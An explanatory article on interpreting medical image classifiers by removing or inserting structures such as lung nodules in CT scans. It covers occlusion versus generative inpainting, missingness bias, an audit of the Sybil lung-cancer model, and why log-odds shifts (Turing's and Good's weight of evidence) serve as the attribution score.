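# Explaining medical image classifiers by inserting and removing structures in scans

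## Explaining a classifier by editing its input

A medical image classifier is a trained model that takes a scan and returns a probability, usually that the patient has a disease or will develop one. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, and people cannot read their millions of internal numbers as reasons for the output. In one family of explanation methods, a researcher therefore changes one thing in the scan, runs the classifier again and measures how much the output changes. The edit can be to a structure, meaning a part that someone reading the scan would name as one object. For example, the researcher might replace a lung nodule with healthy tissue, or insert a nodule where there was none.

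The most detailed example is an audit of Sybil, a network that estimates a person's risk of lung cancer from one CT scan. In *Auditing Sybil*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2026) removed nodules from some real scans, inserted them into others, and recorded how Sybil's risk estimate changed.

### What a classifier returns

The last step in such a network turns a single unbounded number $z$ into a probability $p$ between 0 and 1:

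$$p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The number $z$ is the log-odds, or logit. A probability of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, 10% to about −2.2, and 1% to about −4.6. The Sybil audit measures changes in log-odds because a real change in the evidence may change the probability very little when it is near 0 or 1.

Developers test a classifier by comparing its outputs with what happened to the patients. For risk models, they usually measure the area under the curve (AUC). An AUC of 0.94 means there is a 94% chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who later develops cancer than to a randomly chosen patient who does not (Behrman, 2025, *Sybil AI Model Demonstrates Strong Performance in Predicting Lung Cancer Risk*). An AUC of 0.5 means the model does no better than chance.

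A high AUC doesn't show which features of the scans a classifier used to rank patients. Suppose a hospital tapes monitoring leads to the chests of its sickest patients before scanning them. A network trained on those scans can rank patients well by detecting the leads, and it will keep doing well on new scans from the same hospital. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026) warn in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* that a network may learn artefactual associations of this kind and then do badly on people who were not in its training data. They call an explanation of a single prediction local, and a method that works on an already trained model post hoc. Editing a scan is both, though enough edits across enough patients can give a general picture of the model.

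### Edit, run again, subtract

The procedure has three steps: edit the image, run the classifier on the edited version, and take the difference between the two outputs. Write $f$ for the classifier's log-odds. The log-odds shift of a structure is then

$$\Delta = f(x_{\text{with}}) - f(x_{\text{without}}),$$

where the two scans differ only in whether the structure is there. For a removal, the original scan is $x_{\text{with}}$. For an insertion, it is $x_{\text{without}}$. Either way a positive $\Delta$ means that the structure acts as evidence for the class.

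In a hypothetical example, a classifier predicts a 30% risk from a scan with one nodule. A researcher replaces the nodule with healthy tissue, and the prediction falls to 10%. The log-odds fall from −0.85 to −2.20, so the nodule's shift is +1.35. This shift measures how the nodule affects the classifier's prediction, which may not reflect the patient's actual condition. If a biopsy has found the nodule harmless, +1.35 is still a correct measurement, and it shows how much the nodule wrongly raised the prediction.

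Sobieski and colleagues need only pairs of inputs and outputs, not access to the network's internals, so an auditor could in principle use the same method on a commercial product whose maker keeps the code private.

Most of the difficulty is in the first step, editing the scan. The edit should change the structure and leave everything else alone. The result should also be in-distribution, meaning it resembles the training images closely enough for the classifier's output to be meaningful. A grey box placed over a structure in the lung leaves the rest of the scan alone, but the result doesn't resemble the training images.

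That box is an example of occlusion, which covers a region with a fixed filler such as grey, blur, noise or a mean value before the classifier runs again. Inpainting instead uses a generative model to fill the region with content that fits the surroundings. One such model, the generative adversarial network (GAN), consists of two networks trained against each other, one to produce images and the other to distinguish them from real ones. Another, the diffusion model, learns to turn noise into images step by step. In all these methods, a mask marks the pixels or voxels (3D pixels) that the edit may change.

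The main alternative to editing structures is the saliency map, which gives every pixel an attribution score for how much it contributed to the output. A saliency map can show that a bright patch in the upper lung mattered, but not what the classifier would have predicted if the patch had been healthy tissue.

### Two questions that look alike

In the three steps above, the researcher chooses an edit in advance and measures its effect on the classifier's output as a number.

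"What edit would change the output?" runs the other way. Here the researcher fixes the output, for instance "low risk" for a scan that the classifier rated high, and an algorithm searches for an edited image that gets there while staying close to the original. The result is a counterfactual explanation. Sobieski and colleagues write the search as

$$\arg\min_{\hat{x}} \; s(x, \hat{x}) - \lambda \, p(y' \mid \hat{x}).$$

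The term $s(x,\hat{x})$ measures how much the candidate image $\hat{x}$ differs in content from the original $x$, and $p(y' \mid \hat{x})$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the target output $y'$. The constant $\lambda > 0$ sets the trade-off between a small difference and a high probability.

Editing a chosen structure and searching for a counterfactual have different uses, but people often confuse them because both produce a scan of a patient who never existed. Both results are also called "counterfactual"; *Auditing Sybil* uses the word for scans with an inserted nodule as well as for the results of a search. A search can shrink a nodule, lighten the tissue around it and alter a rib all at once, leaving the reader to work out which of those changes affected the classifier's output. Sobieski and colleagues make this objection when they write that counterfactual explanations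 fail to isolate the contributions of specific features.

When a researcher chooses which structure to edit, the edit isolates that structure's contribution to the classifier's output, but it can only test structures the researcher thought of. If the classifier responds to a taped lead and the researcher only masks nodules, the lead stays in every version of the scan, so comparing the versions never shows its effect. A search for edits that change the output has at least some chance of finding the lead.

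### Sybil

Mikhael, Wohlwend and colleagues (2023) built Sybil to predict lung cancer from a single low-dose CT scan (a stack of X-ray slices taken at reduced radiation), without clinical records or a radiologist's marks. They trained the model on scans from the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST). The trial recruited 53,454 Americans aged 55 to 74 who had smoked at least 30 pack-years (the equivalent of a pack a day for 30 years) and offered half of them three annual CT scans.

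*Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (Gaur, Vitale and colleagues, 2025) describes the computation. A 3D encoder turns the whole scan into a grid of features. Two parallel layers then condense the grid. Max pooling keeps the strongest response for each feature, and attention pooling gives some slices and regions more weight than others. A last layer combines the two results into the cumulative probability of lung cancer over each of the next six years. The developers trained the network five times and average the five outputs.

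The developers also trained the model partly on where to look. According to MIT News' *MIT researchers develop an AI model that can detect future lung cancer*, they had hundreds of scans with visible tumours labelled by hand. Part of the training objective measured whether the model's attention weights matched such labels.

Sybil ranks patients well by their risk of lung cancer. Mikhael and colleagues report one-year AUCs of 0.92 on 6,282 held-out NLST scans, 0.86 on 8,821 scans from Massachusetts General Hospital and 0.94 on 12,280 scans from Chang Gung Memorial Hospital in Taiwan. Behrman describes a later test in Chicago, presented in September 2025, on 2,092 scans from a population that was 62% non-Hispanic Black. The AUC there was 0.94 at one year and 0.79 at six. Most such models get less outside testing than this. AJMC's *Lung Cancer Risk Models Are Multiplying Faster Than They Can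 Be Validated* (2026) reports on a review that found 91 new models, few of them externally validated. Sybil is still a research tool, and FindATrial's *Precision lung cancer screening using AI risk scores and blood biomarkers* lists a prospective study with a planned enrolment of 2,500.

Sybil performs worse in some groups. Gaur and colleagues found an AUC of 0.88 for women and 0.81 for men on NLST scans, and the available clinical factors did not explain the gap. In a hospital cohort of people with persistent nodules, *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* reports a one-year AUC of 0.666. Many of those patients had received contrast dye, which Sybil's training scans lacked, but excluding scans with contrast raised the AUC only to 0.678.

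In *External Testing of a Deep Learning Model for Lung Cancer Risk* (August 2025), Lee, Chae and colleagues report the most suggestive numbers on what Sybil's score depends on. They tested Sybil on 18,057 people from an Asian health-checkup centre and separated cancers already visible on the scan from cancers that appeared later. Among heavy smokers, the AUC was 0.94 for visible cancers and 0.70 for future ones. Among people who had smoked little or never, it was 0.89 for visible cancers and 0.56 for future ones, barely above chance.

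One interpretation is that Sybil bases its score on the lesion when there is one and on traces of smoking when there is not. This fits a finding from the original paper, which Gaur and colleagues cite, that Sybil could classify a person's smoking status, sex, height and weight from the scan. But the subgroups contained only 24 and 41 cancers, and future cancers may be harder to predict in people who do not smoke. More importantly, we cannot tell from an AUC which of the two sources produced a particular patient's score. *Vision-language model-based semantic-guided imaging biomarker for lung nodule malignancy prediction* also says it is unclear what features Sybil and a similar model have captured from the image.

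### Why nodules

Pulmonary nodules are small round or oval growths in the lungs, according to a press release from RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America. They are common and mostly harmless. MIT News lists healed infections and airborne irritants as causes. Some nodules are early cancers, and much of the work of reading a screening scan is deciding which ones.

That makes the nodule a natural unit for an explanation. Doctors already use nodules in their reasoning. The review *Pulmonary nodules* lists several risk calculators (Brock, Mayo, Herder) and management guidelines (Lung-RADS, Fleischner) for detected nodules. A radiologist who is told that one nodule raised the score by a given amount can look at that nodule and disagree. Nodules also suit editing because they are compact. Sobieski and colleagues note that they rarely exceed 0.1% of lung volume, so an edit can leave almost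 the entire scan unchanged.

Sybil's own developers raise a serious objection to this choice. In CHEST Physician's *AI tools like Sybil poised to improve lung cancer screening, risk prediction*, the radiologist Florian Fintelmann, who helped to build the model, criticises rival tools for being "nodule-centric" and says that a scan holds information about future risk beyond its nodules. His colleague Jeremy Wohlwend told MIT News that Sybil had some ability to predict which lung would develop cancer even when people could not see where the cancer was. An explanation based only on nodules would miss this information. The audit therefore treats everything apart from the nodules as one background term, which it estimates by running Sybil on the scan with every nodule removed. This accounts for the background's contribution to the score but does not identify which part of the background matters.

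### What the audit reads, and on which scans

Clinicians who run Sybil get six numbers, the cumulative risk for each year. The audit works with a seventh, the base risk $y_0$. In the audit's notation the yearly risks build on it by adding an amount $O_j \geq 0$ for each year that passes:

$$y_i = y_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{i} O_j, \qquad i = 1, \dots, 6.$$

Sobieski and colleagues take the logit of $y_0$ as their $f$ because Sybil's accuracy declines for later years and the base risk correlates "almost perfectly" with the other outputs. On their internal scans, the correlation is 0.97 with the six-year risk but about 0.90 with the one-year risk, which Sybil predicts best. A shift in the base risk is therefore a good but imperfect guide to a shift in the number a clinician would read.

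The study uses three sets of scans. The first is the NLST, with about 28,000 scans for training and 6,000 for testing, split the same way Sybil's developers split them. Sobieski and colleagues trained their generative model on this set so that it would learn what low-dose chest scans look like. They didn't need labels showing where the nodules were.

The explanations come from the other two sets. One is LUNA25, a public collection for a challenge that compares AI systems with radiologists. Its dataset record, *The LUNA25 Challenge*, lists 4,069 scans from 2,120 patients, with 555 malignant and 5,608 benign nodules. The labels are strong because biopsies confirmed the malignant nodules and the benign ones had stayed stable for two years. The dataset gives only the centre of each nodule, so Sobieski and colleagues had to draw a sphere around it to get a crude mask.

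The last set is internal and contains 243 scans from 145 patients, with more severe disease than a screening programme usually finds. Two expert radiologists outlined its nodules in detail and classified them as malignant or benign. The set is much smaller than LUNA25, but LUNA25 comes from the same trial as Sybil's training data, so only the internal set shows how the model behaves on patients from elsewhere.

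## What it means for a structure to be absent: occlusion and its replacements

After removing a structure from a scan, researchers have to fill the voxels it occupied, because the classifier needs a number for each one. In CT, those numbers measure density on the Hounsfield scale, where air is −1000 and water is 0. Any value they choose therefore corresponds to some material, and the classifier's score depends on which material it is.

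### The sliding grey square

Occlusion is the simplest way to remove a structure from an image. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across photographs to test whether a classifier was locating the object or relying on the scene around it. They recorded the probability of the correct class at each position of the square. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top prediction became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. They concluded that the classifier was locating the objects.

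That conclusion assumes the probability fell because the dog's face was gone, but it may also have fallen because a grey square had appeared. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, give an example where the second effect is clearly larger. A classifier assigned a probability of 0.832 to the correct class for a photograph of a freight car. Covering part of the car with a grey patch lowered this to 0.391. Greying out pieces of the background, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.003. Taken at face value, these numbers would mean the background matters more than the car.

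*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) gives this effect its name. When the researchers masked parts of a flatworm photograph, ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", whether the masked regions were the most important, the least important or random. ViT-S, a vision transformer, kept its original prediction or gave a reasonable alternative. This matters for the lung example because Sybil's encoder is a 3D ResNet.

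Changing the colour of the filler doesn't solve the problem. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) reports that a classifier often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse when the filler was black. Networks trained on images with grey patches performed well with grey filler, but they could still infer the hidden object from the shape of the mask, since a mask shaped like sunglasses is good evidence that the image contained sunglasses.

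The same problem arises with lung nodules. *LDCT image biomarkers that matter most for the deep learning classification* trained networks on small images cut around each of 708 nodules from the NLST, half of them malignant. Networks trained on the full images reached an AUC of 0.81. They still reached 0.76 with the nodule masked out, and 0.78 with only the nodule visible.

The mask followed the nodule's outline, so the hole still showed the nodule's size and shape. Malignant nodules averaged 23 mm across, against 12 mm for benign ones, so the hole's size alone could help a network tell them apart. When a network classified a masked nodule as malignant, its saliency map was concentrated on the border of the hole. The result therefore doesn't show that the surrounding lung is almost as informative as the nodule. The researchers also suspect that the masked areas resembled emphysema, a disease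 that destroys lung tissue and leaves dark patches on CT. These networks were trained on masked images, so they could learn to use the masks. A classifier that wasn't trained on masked images may respond differently, in ways that are hard to predict.

### Averaging over what could have been there

A researcher can also average the classifier's output over everything that might plausibly occupy the region, instead of choosing one filler. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues developed this idea for images in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017) and called it prediction difference analysis. They built on a 2008 method by Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko had also considered marking the missing value as unknown, which few classifiers allow, and retraining the classifier without it, which is impractical for deep networks.

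Write $x_w$ for the contents of a region, $x_{\setminus w}$ for the rest of the image and $c$ for the class. The probability of the class when the region is unknown is

$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus w}) = \sum_{x_w} p(x_w \mid x_{\setminus w})\; p(c \mid x_{\setminus w}, x_w).$$

The sum runs over every possible content of the region. In each term, the first factor is the probability of that content given the rest of the image, and the second is the classifier's output when the region has that content. Statisticians call this marginalising out the region.

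Suppose a classifier predicts a 30% risk from a scan with a nodule, and that only three things could fill the nodule's place: healthy lung (probability 0.90), a blood vessel (0.09) or a nodule (0.01). If the classifier's outputs for the three are 10%, 12% and 30%, the average is

$$0.90 \times 10\% + 0.09 \times 12\% + 0.01 \times 30\% \approx 10.4\%.$$

So the nodule raised the prediction from 10.4% to 30%. With healthy lung as the only filler, the starting point would have been 10%. Absence can mean either that we don't know what is there or that healthy tissue is there. These definitions give similar starting points here only because nodules are rare at any given spot. The starting points could differ greatly for an abnormality that half the patients have.

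The difficult part is the first factor, the probability of each content given its surroundings. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko replaced it with $p(x_w)$, which ignores the surroundings, an approach called marginal sampling. For images, this means pasting in the patch from the same position in other pictures, which often won't fit. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling, 2016), an earlier version of the work, gives the example of a red pixel, which is common enough in photographs but not in a clear blue sky.

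Their alternative is conditional sampling, which fills the hole with content that depends on the surrounding pixels. To make this tractable, they assume that a patch depends mostly on nearby pixels, and in the same way everywhere in the image. For the 2016 version, they fitted a multivariate normal distribution to about 25,000 patches of photographs, which let them sample the middle of a patch given its edge.

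The full algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a small patch, $k$ pixels on each side, and a larger window around it, $l$ pixels on each side.
2. Draw new content for the patch, given the rest of the window. Insert it into a copy of the image and run the classifier. Do this several times and average the probabilities.
3. Subtract the log-odds of this average from the log-odds of the original prediction. Add the result, called the weight of evidence, to the running total of every pixel in the patch.
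4. Slide the patch along and repeat. At the end, divide each pixel's total by the number of patches that covered it.

For photographs, Zintgraf and colleagues used $k=10$, $l=14$ and ten draws per patch, which took between 20 and 70 minutes per image depending on the network. Conditional sampling gave maps more concentrated on the object than marginal sampling, which gave high scores to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours.

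Zintgraf and colleagues also tried the algorithm on brain MRI from 100 people with HIV and 70 without. The images were maps of fractional anisotropy, which is sensitive to microscopic tissue damage. The classifier was a logistic regression with 69.3% accuracy, and explaining one image took about half an hour with $k=3$ and $l=7$. The resulting explanation maps differed between the two groups and from patient to patient, whereas the usual alternative at the time, plotting the regression's weights, gives the same noisy picture for everyone. The researchers "claim no medical validity" for these results, and no expert reviewed the maps. The experiment shows that the method can run on medical volumes, but the classifier is so weak that we can't learn much about HIV from it.

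### When the surroundings give the structure away

Under conditional sampling, a region gets a high score only if the classifier uses it and its neighbours don't predict it. Zintgraf and colleagues treat this as an advantage, since a predictable pixel is redundant, but it can be a serious problem for medical images.

If a mass is 40 pixels wide, a 10-pixel patch in the middle of it sits in a 14-pixel window that contains only mass, so the sampler fills the hole with more mass. The classifier's output barely changes, and the patch scores close to zero. The same happens for every interior patch, so only patches near the edge can get a substantial score, even if the prediction depends entirely on the mass. Emphysema that runs through an entire lung would be even harder to detect, because every patch of it has more emphysema next to it.

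Zintgraf and colleagues expected more sophisticated generative models to lower the scores of predictable pixels even further, because those models predict the missing content more accurately.

The near-zero score correctly measures how much the patch adds once the classifier has the surrounding pixels, but it's a poor measure of whether the classifier uses the mass. To measure that, the researcher has to remove the whole mass, with a mask large enough to leave no rim for the inpainter to extend. This is a strong reason to edit structures rather than patches, but it also means the result depends on the mask. An irregular nodule could extend past a crude spherical mask, like those in the Sybil audit's LUNA25 scans. An inpainter might then regrow part of the nodule from what was left, and the nodule's score would be too small.

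### Replacing the grey patch with an inpainter

Agarwal and Nguyen tested whether better fillers give better explanations. They took three existing methods and replaced the filler in each with the output of DeepFill-v1, a generative inpainter, changing nothing else where they could. The first method was the sliding grey patch. The second, LIME, cuts the image into about 50 irregular pieces, greys out random combinations of them and fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs. The third, Meaningful Perturbation, searches for the smallest area that destroys the prediction when blurred. It was too unstable for the new filler to help, so they first built a simpler version, MP2. They tested the methods on 2,000 photographs of objects from ImageNet and 2,000 of scenes from Places365, all of which the classifiers had labelled correctly.

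They had no ground truth for what the classifiers used, so they relied on indirect measures. One was localisation error, which is how often a box drawn from the attribution map misses the object. Another was the deletion score, which tracks the classifier's probability as pixels are blanked out, starting with those the map ranks highest. The faster the probability falls, the lower the score. Lower is better for both measures.

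| Method | Localisation error, original → inpainted | Deletion score, ImageNet | Deletion score, Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 41.9% → 38.95% | 0.200 → 0.177 | 0.256 → 0.194 |
| LIME | 28.05% → 26.55% | 0.136 → 0.117 | 0.192 → 0.158 |
| MP2 | 24.4% → 24.03% | 0.153 → 0.131 | 0.198 → 0.187 |

The inpainter helped in every comparison in the table, though the gains in localisation are small. Drawing the box around the entire image, which requires no explanation, gives an error of nearly 40%. The grey patch did worse than this, and the inpainted patch did about the same. The deletion scores improved more, but the deletion test blanks out pixels with a fixed value, so it has the same flaw as the methods it is used to evaluate.

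I find their evidence on the mechanism more convincing than the benchmark scores.

When a large grey patch lay entirely outside the object, it changed the classifier's probability by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for an inpainted patch. The classifier labelled about a fifth of LIME's greyed-out images "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom), while its labels for the inpainted images were spread almost evenly over the classes. This also explains why LIME's maps changed when Agarwal and Nguyen changed only the random seed, and why the inpainted version was more consistent. However, ordinary LIME was more consistent on many pictures of birds and medium-sized objects.

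They also measured how thoroughly each filler removes an object. They cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs, filled the hole and ran a classifier that had recognised 92.3% of the originals. It still identified the right species in 26.4% of the blurred images, 13.3% of the grey ones, 8.9% of the inpainted ones and 4.4% of those filled with random noise. By this measure noise beats inpainting, although it looks nothing like a real background. A low recognition rate can't be the only test of a removal, because a filler can also lower the rate by confusing the classifier.

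The inpainter could replace a bird with plausible background, but when Agarwal and Nguyen kept the bird and masked the background, it filled the scene with feathers and beaks. An inpainter extends whatever is left in the image, so it works best when the masked region is small and the surrounding tissue is healthy.

### Which baseline counts as healthy

In medicine, a blank region can itself be a sign of disease. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for integrated gradients, a saliency method that compares the image with a reference image called the baseline. The baseline is usually a black image, with every pixel set to zero.

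The manometry dataset shows why a black baseline fails. In manometry, a catheter records the pressure in the oesophagus during a swallow, and several disorders appear as missing pressure, so a black image resembles the disease. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. Black pixels therefore score zero, even though they are where a doctor would look. A collapsed lung on a chest X-ray can cause the same problem because it may appear as a dark region.

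Geiger and colleagues distinguish two definitions. Under *basic missingness*, the baseline only has to give the classifier no evidence for the disease. *Semantic missingness* adds that the baseline must be a plausible medical image and must stay close to the original. In practice this means the same patient without the disease. They generated such images in two ways, with a diffusion model and with a variational autoencoder (a network that compresses an image to a short code and rebuilds it). They then measured how much of the attribution fell outside the region that experts had marked as diseased:

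| Baseline | Manometry (80 images) | Chest X-ray (263) | Brain MRI (277) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Blurred original | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Random healthy person | 83% | 94% | 75% |
| Same patient made healthy, autoencoder | 72% | 88% | 61% |
| Same patient made healthy, diffusion | 75% | 85% | 60% |

A scan of a different, healthy person is realistic but makes a poor baseline, because it differs from the patient's scan in many ways unrelated to the disease. The generated baselines do better, but most of the attribution still falls outside the marked region on all three datasets.

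It isn't clear how much of that remainder is an error. The measure is higher when a map agrees with the experts, but a classifier may be using something they didn't mark. Geiger and colleagues had this problem when they replaced pixels in order of importance and tracked the classifier's confidence. The results changed with the replacement value. A map that they restricted to the marked region should have done very well, but it didn't do so consistently. Either the classifiers used information from elsewhere or the replaced pixels disrupted their predictions, and the experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

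Their definition also has to change before it can be used in an audit, where absence must depend on the tissue in the scan, regardless of the classifier's output. The definition requires a baseline for which the classifier's output shows no evidence of disease, and their autoencoder method edits the image until the classifier's confidence that it is healthy reaches 99%. An auditor who removes a nodule can't impose that condition, because the auditor wants to measure the classifier's output on the nodule-free scan.

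### Four fillers and five random seeds

Sobieski and colleagues tested how much the choice of filler affects attribution scores for Sybil. On their internal scans, they removed nodules with four simple fillers: the mean of the whole image, the mean of the unmasked part, the median, and a fixed intensity typical of lung tissue. They then calculated the standard deviation of the attribution scores across the four fillers. They also ran their own diffusion inpainting five times from different random starting points and calculated the standard deviation across those runs. On average, the spread across the simple fillers was orders of magnitude larger than the spread across the inpainting runs. They conclude that simple fillers are inconsistent and that their method is stable.

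Density probably explains some of the disagreement. Healthy lung is mostly air, while the mean of a chest scan includes muscle and bone. A ball of mean intensity in the lung would usually be denser than the tissue around it, so it could look like a faint nodule. The fixed lung intensity avoids this but leaves a smooth ball without vessels or texture.

However, the first spread measures disagreement between four different methods, while the second measures how much one method varies across repeated runs. A fixed filler such as grey paint involves no randomness, so five repeats would give identical scores and a spread of zero, lower than the diffusion model's. The matching comparison would use several different inpainters. Sobieski and colleagues compared their own model with two others, Lung-DDPM and MAISI-v2, on how well each reconstructs hidden tissue. Nodule scores from all three would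 show whether the choice of inpainter matters as much as the choice of simple filler.

The test shows that a nodule's occlusion score can depend heavily on an arbitrary choice of filler, so readers of a study that reports only one filler can't tell how much of the score comes from the nodule. It also shows that one inpainting per nodule is enough in most cases, because the inpainter's draws give such similar outputs that averaging many of them, as in the marginalisation formula, would change little. But a small spread is not evidence that the scores are correct. If the inpainter left the same faint smudge in every hole and Sybil responded to it, all five runs would produce the same wrong score.

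## The change in log-odds as the score

After a researcher edits a scan, the classifier returns one probability for the original and one for the edited version. Sobieski and colleagues score the edit by the difference in log-odds rather than the more obvious difference in probability. The reasons for using log-odds go back to codebreaking in the Second World War.

### The logarithm of an odds ratio

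The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 10% risk means odds of 1/9. The log-odds shift is the log-odds with the structure minus the log-odds without it, for removals and insertions alike. Since a difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, the shift equals

$$\Delta = \ln \frac{p_{\text{with}}/(1-p_{\text{with}})}{p_{\text{without}}/(1-p_{\text{without}})}.$$

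The fraction is an odds ratio, and $e^{\Delta}$ is the factor by which the structure multiplies the odds. In the earlier example, a nodule raised a prediction from 10% to 30%, which multiplied the odds by 3.86, from 1/9 to 3/7. The shift of 1.35 is $\ln 3.86$.

The table compares this score with two simpler ones, the difference and the ratio of the probabilities.

| Without → with the structure | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio | Log-odds shift |
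|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% → 10% | 0.08 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 1.69 |
| 50% → 58% | 0.08 | 1.16 | 1.38 | 0.32 |
| 90% → 98% | 0.08 | 1.09 | 5.4 | 1.69 |
| 0.01% → 0.05% | 0.0004 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.61 |

The first three rows have the same difference, but the structure makes the predicted risk five times as high in the first and raises it by only a small proportion in the second. The ratio separates those two rows, but it is close to 1 in the third, which makes that change look trivial. In the third row, the predicted chance of *not* having the disease falls from 10% to 2%, which is the first row in reverse. The log-odds shift is the same size in the first and third rows, because its size doesn't depend on whether the researcher uses the probability of the disease or of its absence.

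### From codebreaking to scans

The statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, a survey from 1985, traces the score to Alan Turing, who used it to break ciphers in 1941. Suppose $H$ is a hypothesis, $E$ is a piece of evidence and $O$ stands for odds. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of $H$ after seeing $E$, and likewise the probability that $H$ is false. Dividing the first by the second cancels the overall probability of the evidence and leaves

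$$O(H \mid E) = O(H) \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

Turing called the last fraction the factor in favour of $H$. Its logarithm is the weight of evidence, so, in Good's words, "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds".

Good's example is a die that is either fair or loaded to give a six one time in three. A six is twice as likely with the loaded die, so each six multiplies the odds that the die is loaded by 2. Any other result multiplies them by 4/5. The natural logarithms of these factors are the weights, +0.69 and −0.22. After three sixes and five other results, the weights add up to +0.96, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by 2.6.

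Good also argues that, under three assumptions, the weight of evidence must be the logarithm of Turing's factor, apart from the choice of base. The assumptions are that the weight depends only on how probable the evidence is if $H$ is true and if $H$ is false, that the final probability depends only on the weight and the initial probability, and that weights from successive pieces of evidence add up. Turing used base 10 and named the unit a ban, after Banbury, the town where the codebreakers' stationery was printed. A tenth of a ban, the deciban, was roughly the smallest change in evidence that a person could perceive. The shifts of 1.69 and 0.32 in the table are 7.4 and 1.4 decibans.

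Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko used the weight of evidence to explain single predictions in 2008, and Zintgraf and colleagues later applied it to images, using base-2 logarithms. Their scores are therefore 1.44 times as large as the same shifts in natural logarithms, which the Sybil audit uses. Because probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, they used the Laplace correction, which replaces $p$ with $(pN+1)/(N+K)$, where $N$ is the number of training examples and $K$ the number of classes. With 28,000 training scans and two classes, the correction would keep the natural log-odds between about −10.2 and +10.2.

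The Sybil audit's score differs from Good's weight of evidence in its starting point. Good starts from not having seen the evidence, while the audit starts from a scan with healthy tissue in the nodule's place, and healthy tissue is evidence too. If a classifier's outputs were exact probabilities, the audit's shift would be the weight of the nodule minus the weight of the healthy tissue, each given the rest of the scan. In the earlier example with three possible fillings, the scan scored 30% with its nodule, 10% with healthy tissue and 10.4% on average. The nodule's weight of evidence is +1.31 and the healthy tissue's is −0.04, so the shift is 1.35.

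### The case for log-odds

Good rejects the difference in probability by comparing three rises of 0.25: from 1/2 to 3/4, from 3/4 to 1, and from 0.9 to 1.15. The second turns a likely hypothesis into a certain one, and the third is impossible. If a scan already scores 95%, inserting a nodule can raise the score by at most five percentage points, however alarming the nodule, whereas log-odds can rise without limit.

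Probabilities also respond less and less as they approach 0 or 1. For a small shift, the change in probability is approximately

$$p(1-p)\,\Delta,$$

and $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a probability of 50% but only about 0.02 at 2%. Suppose a researcher inserts the same nodule into three patients and the classifier adds 1.69 to the log-odds each time. A patient at 2% goes to 10%, one at 50% to 84%, and one at 95% to 99%. The rises of 8, 34 and 4 points would suggest that the classifier treats the nodule differently in each patient, when in fact it responds identically. This matters for a screening model, because most people in a screening programme have a low risk.

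Log-odds also make it possible to add up evidence. In *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) use a simple classifier of breast tumours based on measurements of cell nuclei, which they sorted into ten groups such as radius, area and concavity. For one tumour, the base rate, radius and area counted slightly against malignancy, but concavity and compactness counted strongly for it, and the total favoured malignancy. The sum is exact because the classifier, naive Bayes, treats the measurements as independent within each class.

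This independence does not always hold. Rolls of a die are independent once we know whether the die is loaded, but two nodules in one patient may be scars of the same infection. The second nodule then adds little evidence to the first, and a good classifier *should* give the pair less than the sum of their separate shifts. Taking the log-odds also undoes only the last step of a neural network. Because of Sybil's max pooling, a nodule can have little effect when a larger one has already produced a stronger response, and no transformation of the output can correct for that.

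### The case against

The last row of the table shows the main weakness. A structure that raises the predicted risk from 0.01% to 0.05% gets a shift of 1.61, almost the same shift as a structure that raises it from 2% to 10%. The first change is four extra cases in 10,000 people and would hardly affect anyone's care. Good himself notes that the right action usually depends on costs and benefits as well as on evidence. A log-odds shift is therefore hard to use without the starting probability, and a report to a doctor should give both.

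Because log-odds have no upper limit, they can also cause problems when a classifier is nearly certain. A classifier that drops from 99.999% to 99.9% has shifted by 4.6 in log-odds, although its prediction is practically the same. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) ran into a version of this problem in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*. They searched photographs for the regions that matter most to a classifier, filling the rest with a generative model and scoring the result in log-odds. To make scores comparable across images, they divided each image's drop in log-odds by the drop from replacing the entire image. The resulting score is no longer a weight of evidence.

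Rounding is a problem when auditing a commercial product from its displayed output. If the product shows whole percentages, "1%" could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, a range of 1.1 in log-odds. At 50%, the same rounding covers a range of only 0.04. An auditor who can read the unrounded output avoids this problem.

Then there is calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, among the scans it scores at 10%, about 10% of patients really do develop the disease. Many errors of calibration have roughly the form

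$$f_{\text{actual}} = a\,f_{\text{calibrated}} + b,$$

where $f$ is the log-odds. The constant $b$ cancels when we subtract, which is an advantage of the score. If a model moves to a population where the disease is rarer but otherwise looks the same, correcting its outputs changes only $b$, and every shift stays as it was. The stretch $a$ doesn't cancel. Suppose a classifier's log-odds are twice as far from zero as they should be. Its predictions of 2% and 10% should then have been 12.5% and 25%, and the shift of 1.69 should have been 0.85.

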